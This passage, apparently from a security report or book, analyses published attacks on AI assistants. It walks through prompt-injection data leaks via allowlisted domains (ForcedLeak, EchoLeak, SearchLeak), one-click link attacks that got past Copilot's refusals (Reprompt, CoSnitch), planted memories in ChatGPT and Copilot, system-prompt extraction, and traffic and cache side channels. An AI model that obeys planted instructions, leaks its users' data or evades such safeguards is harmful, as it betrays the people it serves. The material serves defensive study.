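The same pattern has appeared outside Microsoft. In September 2025, Sasi Levi and Noma Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, disclosed ForcedLeak, a flaw in Agentforce, which adds AI agents to Salesforce's customer-management software. A business using Salesforce can put a form on its website where potential customers, or "leads", leave their details. Anyone could use such a form to plant instructions where the agent would later read them. When an employee asked about that lead, the agent could follow those instructions.

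Salesforce had a policy that blocked images from untrusted sites. Its allowlist may have been correct when it was written, but one domain on it had since expired and nobody had removed it. The researchers registered the domain and received the details of leads in their server's log. In the formula above, *A* had stayed the same while one of its members moved into *O*. Willison reports that Salesforce corrected the list and then added a mechanism called "Trusted URLs", which keeps the agent from producing links to untrusted sites.

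In the Superhuman case of January 2026, the email assistant could load images from the domain where Google hosts documents. Google Forms is on the same domain, so an image request could submit data to a form that an outsider had created. The outsider could then read the data, even though Google still owned the domain.

Two days later, Willison recorded a finding about Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with a user's files. By default, it can contact only a list of approved domains, a restriction meant to prevent this kind of theft. PromptArmor, an AI security company, showed that files could leave through an approved Anthropic service that other customers also used. In May 2026, Willison recorded another finding, about Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. The agent could send messages to its own user without asking for approval, and opening one could load outside images. The danger came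 from displaying the message, so it existed even if no message reached the wrong person.

| Case | Entry point | Permitted relay | Data at risk | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Email | Microsoft Teams service | Anything in Copilot's context | Fixed before publication |
| ReLeak images, 2026 | Email | Bing | Confidential data Copilot could retrieve | Server-side fix, 15 November |
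| ReLeak files, 2026 | Email | Background processing of stored files | The same | Server-side fix, 11 November |
| ReLeak code, 2026 | Email | None: the sandbox contacted the server directly | The same | Server-side fix, 17 September |
| ForcedLeak, 2025 | Public web form | Expired domain still on the allowlist | Details of sales leads | List corrected, links restricted |
| Superhuman, 2026 | Email | Google's document domain | Dozens of emails, some legal or medical | Fix issued |
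| Claude Cowork, 2026 | Planted instructions | A service of the vendor's own | Files the agent could see | None recorded by Willison |
| Copilot Cowork, 2026 | Planted instructions | Images in messages to the user | Files in OneDrive | None recorded by Willison |

In most of these cases the safeguard worked as designed. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, and Claude Cowork contacted only approved domains. Somebody had approved each site because of who owned it or because the product needed it, and the mistake was to treat that approval as evidence that the site would keep data private. A reputable site can still store or forward whatever it receives, and many exist to do exactly that.

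Vendors' own domains are especially hard to allowlist safely. A company naturally trusts its own domains, and its products often need them to work. But a large company's domains host many services, built by different teams for different purposes. The developer who put Teams on Copilot's allowlist would have needed to know about every service at those addresses that could contact another site, and could easily have missed one.

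Google's programming tool Antigravity had the same problem. In November 2025, its default allowlist of outside sites included one where anyone could record incoming requests, according to Willison. Google listed data theft through prompt injection as a known issue and was working on a fix.

The ReLeak sandbox doesn't fit this account. According to Microsoft's documentation, the sandbox allowed no destinations at all, so the leak was a failure of isolation rather than abuse of a permitted destination. The saved-file exit fits only partly, since the background service that followed the link seems to have applied no effective list of permitted destinations of its own. As in the other cases, the protection at the display made no difference, because filtering what Copilot showed the employee didn't limit what a file service or a Python program could send.

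Another approach is to restrict addresses by where they come from rather than where they lead. Anthropic does this by preventing Claude's tool for opening web pages from visiting addresses that the model has composed itself, though this rule has also had a loophole.

### Whether each new feature adds an exit

Faisal generalizes from ReLeak that every new capability of an assistant is a new route for data to leave. Cato's researchers wrote that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. They have a commercial interest in that conclusion, as their employer sells AI security products, but the history of Copilot offers it some support, because two useful features, creating files and running code, each became a way for data to leave.

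The Bing exit is weaker support because it needed no new feature. Copilot's answers could already load images in 2025, and the old exit reopened through a different relay. This may be the more worrying kind of failure, since Microsoft had known since EchoLeak that image addresses could carry data out through one of its own services.

Faisal's rule is too strong if taken literally. A feature adds an exit only if it can cause a request, message or upload whose destination or content the model can influence, and if an outsider can read the result. A tool that rewrites a paragraph in a friendlier tone doesn't add an exit. Neither would a code interpreter with working isolation, since its output would go only to the employee. Whether a feature is an exit depends on its network access, which a developer can test before release.

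Some features instead increase the amount of data that can leave through an existing exit. Microsoft's *RM519570* (2025), an entry in the company's product roadmap, describes a change to Copilot's code interpreter, which used to run on files that the user had uploaded or explicitly attached. Microsoft has since launched the change, and the interpreter can now also analyse files that Copilot finds through its own search. The feature opens no connection to the outside, so reviewers who looked only for new exits would approve it. But if the sandbox leaks, an instruction in an email may now be able to give the code access to many more files, without the employee choosing any of them.

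The number of combinations also grows faster than the number of features. A hypothetical assistant with four places where outsiders can plant text, five stores of private data and two exits has 4 × 5 × 2 = 40 possible routes, if any of these can work together. Adding a third exit raises the total to 60, as does adding two more places to plant text. In the original setup, closing one exit removes 20 routes at once. Vendors therefore have good reason to concentrate on exits, provided they find them before attackers do.

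These flaws are getting easier for both attackers and vendors to find. Antipov describes how, in the ReLeak work, AI agents directed by Cato's researchers created test scenarios, analysed the cases in which Copilot refused, and used that analysis to adjust the next tests. A vendor can search its own product the same way, with the advantage of seeing the source code and the allowlist.

We can't estimate from these cases what share of new features leak data, because researchers publish the leaks they find and seldom report on a file format or chart tool that leaked nothing. The known cases could come from a few badly isolated features or from a much more general problem. They still give developers reason to check, for each new feature, which component will make the next network request and whether the existing safeguards cover it. For Copilot's saved files, a background service made the request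 minutes after the conversation had ended.

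## How web links and stored memories carry an attacker's request

EchoLeak's email had to sit in a mailbox until the victim asked a question that happened to retrieve it. Attackers could reach some assistants more directly, through a link to the assistant's own website with a request written into the address. When someone clicked the link, the assistant carried out the request in that person's account, so the attacker didn't have to guess what the victim would ask.

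### A question inside an address

For decades, the address of a search engine's results page has usually contained the query, so opening the address repeats the search. Many AI assistants have adopted this feature. *Reprompt* (2026), a report from the data security vendor Varonis, explains that text in the address fills the assistant's input box as the page loads, so a bookmark or another program can open the assistant with a question in place. On some assistants, the question also ran immediately, as if the user had typed it and pressed Enter. Other security companies had already described the feature in ChatGPT and Perplexity.

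When a user opens a stranger's link to an AI assistant, the assistant treats the text in the link as an instruction, and it may be able to read the user's mail and contact other sites while carrying it out. In a link to a search engine, the same text can do little more harm than bring up an unwanted page of results.

This attack combines features of NIST's two categories. A third party writes the text, as in indirect prompt injection, but it reaches the model as the user's own message, as in direct injection. Many defences against planted documents therefore don't address it. The system Willison hoped for in 2022, with separate slots for instructions and data, would ignore an order in an email but obey one in a link, because the software would put the link's text in the instruction slot. A classifier that screens emails for hidden commands wouldn't help much either, since a user's message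 is supposed to contain commands. The mistake happens before the model reads anything, when the website treats the request in the link as if the person who opened it had written it.

This mistake is a newer version of cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page makes a signed-in user's browser submit something, such as a bank transfer. Sites usually prevent that by putting a secret value in their own forms that outsiders can't guess. This doesn't work for a feature meant to accept links from other sites. The closest substitute is for the assistant to fill in the text box and wait for the user to press Enter, which at least lets them see the text before it is sent.

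Email filters tend to let these links through because they lead to the vendor's real website. As The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* points out, a filter that checks a domain's reputation would pass a link to microsoft.com. A filter could also examine the rest of the address, but a long question in plain English is normal there because the feature is designed to carry one. Employees who check the domain before clicking will find the correct one. They are already signed in, so the page won't ask for a password, which might have made them suspicious.

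Varonis found three flaws of this kind in Microsoft's assistants. Two were in Copilot Personal, the consumer assistant built into Windows and the Edge browser, and one was in the search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product for businesses.

| | Reprompt | SearchLeak | CoSnitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Copilot Personal | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Copilot Personal |
| Data within reach | Name, location, chat history | Emails, calendar, company files | Connected email, files and calendar; chat history; memories |
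| Reported | 31 August 2025 | No published date | December 2025 |
| Fixed | 13 January 2026 | By 4 June 2026 | 18 August 2026 |
| CVE | None in Varonis's report | CVE-2026-42824 | CVE-2026-24301 |

### Reprompt

In Reprompt, the link's text ran as the user's request, so the researchers only needed a way to get data out. Copilot Personal could open web pages, and a page's address can carry data just as an image's can. Microsoft had anticipated this, and according to Varonis, Copilot usually refused to open an address without a good reason and could strip sensitive data from the address before sending the request.

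The researchers got past the refusal by making the request look like part of a harmless task. The second safeguard covered only the first web request. In one test, the researchers used a made-up secret phrase, known as a canary, to recognise a leak without exposing real data. Copilot removed the phrase from the first request but left it in the second. Varonis suspects that Microsoft limited the check to keep Copilot fast.

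From then on, each page that Copilot opened from the researchers' server contained another question, which could depend on the previous answer. The attack therefore began as a user's request and continued as indirect prompt injection. A security team couldn't have told from the original link what data would leave, because most of the questions weren't in it.

Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) lists the target's name, location and details from past chats among the stolen data. Varonis says an attacker could also have asked about recently opened files and holiday plans. The attack needed no connectors because Copilot already had this information.

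The victim saw Copilot's ordinary page open and a conversation start by itself. In the simplest version, a user could easily see which details were being sent out, and Varonis gives this as a reason for moving the questions to the server. Even closing the tab immediately after the click didn't stop the leak, because the session stayed valid and Copilot kept working without the page.

Microsoft released the fix 135 days after the report, according to Red Hot Cyber's exact dates in the table. There was no evidence of real attacks at the time, according to Malwarebytes' *"Reprompt" attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* (2026).

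### SearchLeak: one AI flaw and two ordinary web flaws

Reprompt didn't affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, but within months the same method, a request placed in a link, worked there too. Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, describes being surprised that it still worked, given the extra safeguards businesses are supposed to get. Dor Yardeni, director of security research at Varonis, confirmed to Underhill (2026), in *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, that both attacks used the same delivery method.

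The affected feature, Enterprise Search, finds emails, meetings and files but doesn't hold general conversations like the full assistant. Search is still most of what a data thief needs, and the model behind the search box treated the text as instructions as well as search terms. An attacker could therefore use the link to tell Copilot to find an email and put its subject line into the address of an image, though the image still had to get past two safeguards.

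Microsoft knew that one of Copilot's answers might contain markup that makes a browser load an image, so its software wrapped the answer in a code block, which tells the browser to show markup as plain text. But the software added the code block only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it could load the image before the code block was added.

Suppose an answer takes eight seconds to write and the image's address is complete after three. The browser requests the image at about the third second, five seconds before the wrapper appears. The finished answer contains no working image, but the browser has already sent the request. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two events happens first. Here the safeguard could hardly have acted first, since it always started after the last word of the answer.

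The browser's Content Security Policy should still have blocked the image, but its allowlist included Bing, which has a search-by-image feature. A user supplies the address of a picture, and Bing's servers download the picture to analyse it. The victim's browser contacted Bing, as the policy permitted, and Bing contacted the researchers' server with the subject line still in the address. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery, because an outsider gets someone else's server to make a request. EchoLeak had sent data out through a Teams service in much the same way.

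The attack needed all three flaws. Without the request in the link, the attacker couldn't have put an image into the answer. If the wrapper had been applied earlier, the browser would have shown the image's address as text, and without Bing, it would have refused to load the image. Taler notes that security engineers have known the second and third kinds of flaw for years, and calls the first the new, AI-specific part. That seems right about this attack, though the underlying error is also old. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official record of the flaw, classes it as command injection, a category that is older than AI assistants and covers programs that let a visitor's text become part of a command. The record rates the flaw "Critical" but gives it a CVSS score of only 6.5.

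It is unclear from the record which of the three flaws Microsoft repaired. The ReLeak researchers still got images out through Bing later that year, so the repair either addressed another part of the chain or blocked only one way of using Bing.

A victim would have seen Copilot "thinking" for a moment and then an answer that might look odd. The wrapper may have displayed the image's address, with the stolen words in it, after the data had been sent. The researchers' demonstration took an email's subject line. Many services put login codes there, and The Next Web points out that these codes often stay valid for several minutes. The longer list of exposed data, including meeting notes and salary files, is based on what the search could reach, not on a separate test of each kind.

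Taler doesn't say when the flaw was reported to Microsoft. Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists the CVE number as reserved on 30 April, so Microsoft may have known by then, but companies also reserve these numbers in batches. Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its own servers by the time it published the record on 4 June. A one-click flaw of the same class came to light in Atlassian's assistant in August, according to Mascellino's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (2026).

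### CoSnitch

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes the ordinary link to Copilot Personal as safer than the one in Reprompt, because it placed the request in the input box and waited for the user to press Enter. But an undocumented option in the address made the request run immediately.

The researchers learned about this option from Copilot. They asked why a request couldn't run on its own and kept questioning the reasons in its answers, until one answer mentioned the option but described it as no longer working. The researchers tried it, and it worked. Varonis calls this method of questioning "meta-hacking" and expects it to work on any AI agent with a chat interface, but one success is weak evidence for that. Language models often describe their own software inaccurately, as Copilot did here. Its answer was useful because the researchers could check it by opening a link.

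Connectors made the consequences worse than in Reprompt. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* explains that without connectors, the link could expose only what the victim had shared with Copilot. Connectors extended its reach to Gmail, Google Drive, OneDrive and a calendar. In one test, Copilot retrieved the full text of an email containing a password. Gmail worked correctly, because the user had given Copilot permission to read the mailbox, but Copilot's software treated any request to use that permission as coming from the user.

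The data left through Copilot's tool for opening web pages, so no image had to load in the victim's browser. To anyone monitoring the network, the request looked like Copilot's routine web traffic. As in Reprompt, the victim saw a Copilot page open, and closing it didn't stop a request that had already started.

Microsoft took about eight months to fix CoSnitch. Varonis reported it before the Reprompt fix came out, so for some weeks Microsoft had two open reports of links that carried requests into the same product. Microsoft gives CoSnitch a CVSS score of 8.8, says customers need to do nothing, and credits two finders besides the one at Varonis, but doesn't explain what it changed. Varonis has seen no evidence of real attacks.

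### What an assistant remembers

CoSnitch had another part, which could have affected the victim long after the first conversation. It used Copilot's memory.

A language model retains nothing between conversations. To make an assistant seem to remember, developers give the model a tool that saves short notes, such as "works in finance" or "prefers brief answers". The software then adds these notes to later contexts. OpenAI introduced this feature in ChatGPT in February 2024 and extended it to free and paying users that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024).

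An outsider can exploit both the saving and the recall of memories. When the assistant reads a web page that contains an instruction to save something, it may use the memory tool as if the user had asked. In later conversations, the assistant receives the note as background about the user, alongside the user's own preferences and without the page it came from.

Suppose the employee with the budget question asks for a summary of a supplier's web page on Monday, and the page plants a false note in the assistant's memory. When they ask about the budget on Friday, the note appears in the context beside the finance director's figures, even though the supplier's page isn't there and no search has retrieved anything from outside. So untrusted text can be combined with private data in a later conversation than the one where the assistant first read it. This also weakens the rule David C described,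 under which an assistant loses privileges after reading a stranger's words, because the rule wouldn't apply on Friday unless the software had recorded where the note came from.

The usual responses to a hacked account don't remove the note, because it is stored with the account on the vendor's servers. Changing the password and ending all sessions lock out people who know the old password or are already signed in, but this attacker never signed in. A new laptop loads the same account and its memory.

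### From ChatGPT in 2024 to Copilot

The security researcher Johann Rehberger showed the danger of ChatGPT's long-term memory within months of its introduction. *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, his account on Embrace The Red, begins with a report to OpenAI in April 2023 that ChatGPT could leak data through images. That December, OpenAI added a check on whether an address was safe to display, but it ran in the user's app instead of on OpenAI's servers, and only the web version had it. The iPhone app remained vulnerable, and the Android and Mac apps released in 2024 had the same gap.

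In May 2024, Rehberger reported that a web page could plant false memories in ChatGPT. OpenAI closed the report as a matter of model safety, not security. That distinction holds only if the assistant has no way to send data out, in which case a false memory makes it less reliable but leaks nothing. In June, Rehberger combined a false memory with a way to send data out of ChatGPT's Mac app. A web page planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory to include an image in its answers, and the image's address carried the conversation to Rehberger's server. From then on, everything the user typed and every reply leaked, including in new chats.

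The user could have seen very little of this, because they had opened or analysed an untrusted page once and the image in later answers could be invisible.

In September 2024, OpenAI fixed the Mac app in the usual way, by blocking the route the data took out, but this left the attacker's text in memory. Rehberger stressed that websites and documents could still write memories, and advised users to review theirs. If someone later found another way to send data out, instructions planted months earlier could start leaking it without any new contact with the victim. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a later attack on ChatGPT in which instructions from a shared file entered memory. ChatGPT then carried out the attacker's task before answering each new question. Radware, which sells security products, got data out both through images and through OpenAI's own servers.

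Microsoft 365 Copilot gained a memory feature in 2025, and Rehberger found that a document could add or delete entries. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes a live demonstration in which a planted preference made Copilot answer English questions in Mandarin. A more serious version made Copilot look for passwords. The victim asked for a summary of a biography of Einstein, received a normal one, and answered a routine question about whether it had been helpful. The memory tool ran only after that reply, which made it harder for safeguards to distinguish the planted instruction from something the user wanted. When the user later pasted a password into a new chat, Copilot displayed a small web preview that sent the password to an outside server by loading a font, which the browser's policy restricted less strictly than images.

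When Copilot saved a memory, it displayed "Memory updated" in small type below the user's message. A user who noticed this could have checked what was saved, but an employer investigating afterwards would have had less evidence. Rehberger quotes Microsoft's documentation, as of April 2026, as confirming that memory actions leave no entries in its audit log, although the memory feature was on by default. Microsoft reported the memory flaws fixed in December 2025 and closed the route for sending data out, under CVE-2026-24299, on 5 March 2026. Rehberger thinks the memory fix consists of better-trained models and filters on incoming text, which would make planted notes less likely but still possible.

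CoSnitch's memory stage followed the same pattern in Copilot Personal. The victim asked Copilot to summarise a web page containing instructions that a human reader wouldn't see. Copilot returned a plausible summary and saved the attacker's text to memory. As demonstrated, this stage needed more than one click because the victim had to ask for the summary. Varonis also says that a request in a link could write to memory, which would have brought this stage back to a single click. The companies behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons already use ready-made requests to write to memory in this way.

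In one of the CoSnitch tests, the false memory led Copilot to report that a known software vulnerability posed no risk. Microsoft rated both numbered flaws as requiring some action by the victim, but its SearchLeak score covers only lost confidentiality, while its CoSnitch score also covers serious damage to integrity and availability. The record doesn't give the reason, though an attacker's ability to change what Copilot has stored about its user would explain the integrity rating.

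Varonis describes the planted memory as "persisting forever", which is true only if nobody deletes it. According to Notebookcheck's *Microsoft Copilot revealed its own flaw, one link read your inbox* (2026), users can open a list of everything Copilot has stored about them and delete entries one at a time or all at once. Notebookcheck adds that an entry that doesn't belong tends to stand out, though a false preference for a particular supplier might look like something the user had once mentioned. Rehberger recommends that assistants save a memory automatically only when the user's original message clearly asks for it, and otherwise suggest the memory and wait for approval. Users would have to approve more memories, but they would see each one before it affected an answer.

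## What leaks through questions, network traffic and shared servers

The attacks described so far all relied on text that an outsider had planted where the assistant would read it. Other leaks need no planted text in the victim's email or documents. An ordinary user can sometimes get an assistant to recite its hidden instructions, someone on the same Wi-Fi network can learn the topic of an encrypted conversation, and one customer of an AI company can find out what another has sent. Assistants also occasionally expose data when no one is attacking them.

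### Asking for the instructions

Developers often treat an assistant's system instructions as private. The instructions may describe its tools or a company's refund rules, and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, warns that they sometimes contain passwords or access keys. But the model has to read the instructions to follow them, and it can repeat anything in its context.

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) tested how well models protect secrets in their system prompts. The study, called Nevan, covered 363 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from many developers. Each model received the same short system instructions, which contained a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, then wrote to each model as an ordinary user and tried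 to get the code. Software removed the code from every reply before the agent saw it, so the agent couldn't carry the answer from one model to the next. The researchers counted a "capture" only if the exact code appeared in a reply.

The agent captured the code from 296 models and failed with 50. Another 17 couldn't take part, some because they produced only audio. The "eight in ten" in the title is the share of all 363 models, and among the 346 that could answer, the rate was 86 percent. The captures took little effort, as 234 of them used techniques the researchers had chosen before the campaign, and most of the successful conversations consisted of a single message.

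The agent failed to get the code from 50 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which were among the newest in the catalogue when the researchers froze it on 6 October 2026. In about 2,700 further conversations, mostly with models that had resisted so far, it got the code only once more, whereas some other models had disclosed it in their first reply. A newer model isn't always safer, though, since the agent never got the code from GPT-5 but did get it from several later OpenAI models.

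A capture shows that a model followed a user's request over an explicit system instruction at least once. Serpa and colleagues claim no more than that. They didn't repeat each successful attempt to see how often it worked, so a captured model might disclose its code every time or one time in fifty. The code was also a meaningless string, and a model might be less likely to disclose something it recognised as a credit card number. A failure is even weaker evidence, because it shows only that the techniques the agent tried didn't work.

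The study's results can't be used to rank the techniques. Of 300 captures, including those of four models released after the freeze, 170 involved a language other than English, and 119 of those involved French. But the researchers tried French first and removed each captured model from the queue, so they tried the other languages only on models that had already resisted French.

Nevan tested models without search, tools or filters. The evidence on finished products comes from older work that Serpa and colleagues cite. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions. In 2025, Ogundoyin and colleagues found that 92.2 percent of the 14,904 they studied were vulnerable to extraction. In 2023, Liu and colleagues tested 36 commercial AI apps and found 31 vulnerable to prompt injection, which in some cases let attackers steal the app's instructions. Ten vendors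 confirmed the flaws. Outsiders have also published the system instructions of more than 30 AI products on the code-sharing site GitHub.

Such a leak does little harm if the instructions contain nothing secret, although a description of an assistant's tools may help someone plan another attack. If they contain a database password, the leak is as serious as any other password leak. OWASP advises developers not to treat system instructions as secret or use them as a security control, and Serpa and colleagues reach the same conclusion.

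### Asking for the documents

An assistant's document collection raises a similar problem, and its severity depends on whose permissions the search uses. Copilot's permission check limits employees to files they could open anyway, but a customer-service assistant on a public website has no such check. Its users have no accounts on the company's file system, so it searches the same collection for everyone. The developer relies on the model to answer from the documents without disclosing the documents themselves.

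Each answer can reveal only the few passages that the search retrieved, so copying a collection takes many questions. As a rough illustration, take a manual of 100,000 tokens. With OpenAI's default pieces of 800 tokens, half overlapping, the software would split it into about 250 pieces. Suppose each question retrieves five of them at random and the model repeats them in full. Any given piece then has a 98 percent chance of staying hidden from one question, and the share that a user has seen after *m* questions is

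$$1-0.98^{m}$$

That is 64 percent of the passages after 50 questions and 87 percent after 100. A real search isn't random, so some passages would keep coming back while others never appeared. The model might also summarise or refuse. Still, a limit of a few questions per visitor would protect most of a large collection, though it would do little to protect a two-page price list.

An outsider can also work out whether a particular document is in a collection without extracting any text, which is called membership inference. The document's presence alone can be sensitive, because if a law firm's assistant has someone's divorce papers, that person is probably a client. The outsider asks questions that the document would answer and checks whether the assistant does better than it could by guessing.

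An attacker can judge whether a document is in an assistant's collection more reliably by asking several questions about it than by asking one. Suppose the assistant answers 90 percent of these questions correctly if it has the document and 60 percent if it doesn't. An attacker who asks ten questions and treats nine or more correct answers as a sign that the document is there would detect 74 percent of the documents in the collection and wrongly flag 5 percent of those that aren't.

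The attacker needs to know the document's contents fairly well to write the questions, so membership inference can confirm a suspicion but not reveal an unknown file. If only one in 100 of the documents the attacker asks about is in the collection, just 14 percent of the positive results will be right, and the rest will be false alarms.

### What encrypted traffic gives away

Someone who can't use the assistant at all may still be able to watch its traffic. An internet provider, a government or another customer in a coffee shop can record the encrypted messages that pass between a user and an AI company. Encryption hides the content of these messages but not their size. With the ciphers that most websites now use,

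$$\text{size of encrypted message}=\text{size of text}+C$$

where *C* is a small constant. On an ordinary web page this reveals little about particular words. AI assistants, however, display their answers as the model writes them, and many services send each token in its own message.

If the assistant replies "The budget is due Friday" and *C* is 100 bytes, the messages are 103, 107, 103, 104 and 107 bytes long, counting the space before each word. An eavesdropper therefore knows the length of every word. "The doctor is now asleep" would produce the same sizes, so the lengths alone don't identify the reply. But they rule out nearly every other sentence, and a language model can guess the most plausible of those that remain.

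In a 2024 paper, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky trained a language model to turn sequences of token lengths back into sentences and recovered part of the assistants' answers. They called this a remote keylogging attack. Cloudflare, a network company that also hosts AI models, responded that March by adding a random amount of filler to each message, as the researchers had proposed.

Some services send several tokens together, which hides the length of each one. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) asked whether an eavesdropper could still identify a conversation's topic from the size and timing of the traffic, without trying to recover any words. This is a side channel, because the information doesn't come from the assistant's answers themselves. Both researchers work at Microsoft, which hosted some of the models they tested.

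The researchers chose one target topic, whether money laundering is legal, and wrote 100 versions of the question. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, a question-and-answer website. They inserted extra spaces to make every request different, so that the AI companies' servers couldn't reuse earlier work. They recorded the encrypted replies and trained three kinds of classifier to recognise the target topic from the sizes and arrival times of the messages. They held back a fifth of the question versions for the final test, so that it used wordings that weren't in the training data.

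The researchers scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100 percent for a classifier that finds every target conversation with no false alarms. On 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97 percent. Size alone was usually enough. The lowest score for any model was 71 percent.

Sending tokens in groups helped, but not consistently. Services that sent more than 50 tokens at a time were among the hardest to classify. But the classifiers scored 99 percent on two models that sent about four tokens at a time and only 78 percent on a model that sent them one at a time, for reasons the researchers don't explain.

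The test compared questions on only one topic with questions on subjects as varied as rainbows and coding courses, so it doesn't show whether an eavesdropper could tell a question about money laundering from one about tax evasion. Each conversation was also just one question and one answer. McDonald and Bar Or think longer conversations would reveal more. In a larger test on GPT-4o, with about 121,000 recorded conversations, the classifiers improved with more training data.

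### Rare topics and false alarms

Most people who use an assistant never ask about money laundering, so an eavesdropper is looking for something rare. Recall is the share of target conversations that a classifier finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. If a fraction *π* of conversations is on the topic, the classifier has recall *r*, and it wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the others, then

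$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

If one in 10,000 conversations is on the target topic, a million conversations include 100 on that topic. With 50 percent recall, the classifier finds 50 of them. If its false-positive rate is 0.01 percent, or one in 10,000, it also wrongly flags about 100 of the other 999,900 conversations. Only 50 of its roughly 150 alarms are then correct, so its precision is about 33 percent.

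McDonald and Bar Or report much better figures. At the same ratio of 10,000 to one, they project 100 percent precision for 17 models at 20 percent recall. At 50 percent recall, precision stays at 100 percent for eight of those models and falls to 10.5 percent or less for the other nine.

Such a large fall suggests that the perfect scores rest on little data. Four models have a precision of exactly 10.5 percent, which is what one would get from a single false alarm among about 2,340 background conversations, or a fifth of the 11,716. The other low figures fit the same pattern. If the researchers tested the classifiers on a fifth of the conversations, "100 percent" means no false alarms in about 2,340. By a standard statistical rule, zero errors in *n* trials is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3/*n*, here 0.13 percent. At that rate and 50 percent recall, precision would be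 under 4 percent, so a test of this size can only place the true figure between about 4 and 100 percent. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading because the projection goes far beyond the traffic they tested.

The precision an eavesdropper needs depends on what happens to the people flagged. At 33 percent precision, a flag would be useless as proof against anyone, but one in three flagged conversations would be what the eavesdropper was looking for, compared with one in 10,000 of all conversations. That may be enough for a government that wants a list of people to watch more closely. Watching the same person over several conversations would also help distinguish a repeated interest from a false alarm.

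The researchers notified the providers of all 28 models in June 2025 and published that November. OpenAI and xAI dealt with the problem in August, Mistral in September, and Microsoft, which rated it moderate, in October. Others declined to make changes or never replied. All the published scores predate the fixes.

OpenAI and Microsoft now add random filler to their messages. In a test on one Microsoft-hosted model, this lowered a classifier's score from 97.5 to 92.9 percent. McDonald and Bar Or think even this small drop probably removes the practical risk from current methods. This is plausible because, when the topic is rare, a slightly less accurate classifier can raise many more false alarms for every correct one. The filler does not hide when messages are sent. Adding fake messages at random moments disguises both timing and size, but doubles or triples the traffic.

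### Another customer's prompt in the cache

AI companies run many customers' requests on the same computers. A model has to process every token of a prompt before it writes anything, which takes time and money. With prompt caching, the company can store the results and reuse them when a later prompt begins with the same tokens. This saves enough that OpenAI charges 90 percent less for cached tokens on its GPT-5 models.

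Caching also makes the first word of the reply arrive sooner. If all customers share one cache, someone can send a prompt and learn from a fast reply that another customer has recently sent the same text. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested for this at 17 companies that sell access to models. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then used another account to send a prompt that shared the first 95 percent of those letters, and timed the reply. They compared 250 such times with 250 for entirely new prompts, and counted a difference as real only if chance would produce one that large less than once in 100 million tests.

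In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues found caching at eight of the 17 companies they tested, and seven of these shared a cache among all customers. OpenAI was one of the seven because of its embedding model. Its chat model shared cached prompts only within a customer's own organisation, as its documentation stated. The timings also revealed an unpublished detail of the embedding model's internal design. After Gu and colleagues reported the results, at least five companies made changes, and OpenAI stopped sharing the embedding model's cache between customers.

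Reading a stranger's prompt this way is much harder than detecting it. Gu and colleagues tried to guess a prompt one token at a time by looking for the guess that got the fastest response, but they couldn't make this work. One extra cached token changed the response time too little to measure, and after one wrong guess no later token could match, because the cache matches only text that is identical from the beginning. Repeating the measurement didn't help, since sending a guess puts that guess in the cache. Even detecting a match became unreliable for prompts much shorter than 1,000 tokens. The attack is therefore mostly useful for confirming that someone has sent a long text that the attacker already has. Gu and colleagues suggest that it may be more dangerous for standard forms, where an attacker knows all the text except a name or a diagnosis.

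Many companies now keep separate caches for separate customers, but this protection works only if they can tell their customers apart. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested three model providers in late 2025 and found no cache sharing between accounts that contacted them directly. Fahey then sent similar prompts through a gateway, a service that passes its users' requests to many providers. The gateway signed in to each provider with its own account, so the provider treated all the gateway's users as one customer and let them share a cache.

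Fahey detected cache sharing between users at all three providers tested through the gateway. One provider's replies include the number of tokens read from the cache, so Fahey didn't need to measure timing there, and these counts showed cached text in every cross-user test. At another, the sharing was detectable only from timings, and at the third it affected 4.8 percent of requests. The sharing stopped when users supplied their own credentials for the provider. Fahey reported the problem in November 2025. The gateway's staff acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but didn't respond after Fahey gave them access. Fahey reports no fix.

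Fahey's tests, which used random prompts, show that one user's text can speed up another user's request through the gateway, but they don't recover any text. Fahey also warns that users could reconstruct each other's prompts token by token, and credits Gu and colleagues with showing that this is feasible, though they had tried and failed. The result is still important because the providers had already fixed this problem. Their fix assumed that each account belonged to one customer, which isn't true when an intermediary company serves several customers through one account.

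### One internal service for separate accounts

In September 2026, Check Point Research, part of a company that sells security products, reported a more direct leak between accounts. ChatGPT runs a user's code in a container, a sandbox that can't contact other accounts' containers. But all the containers could reach an internal OpenAI service that supplied software they sometimes needed to install. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, the researchers found that one container could leave text on this service and another account's container could read it.

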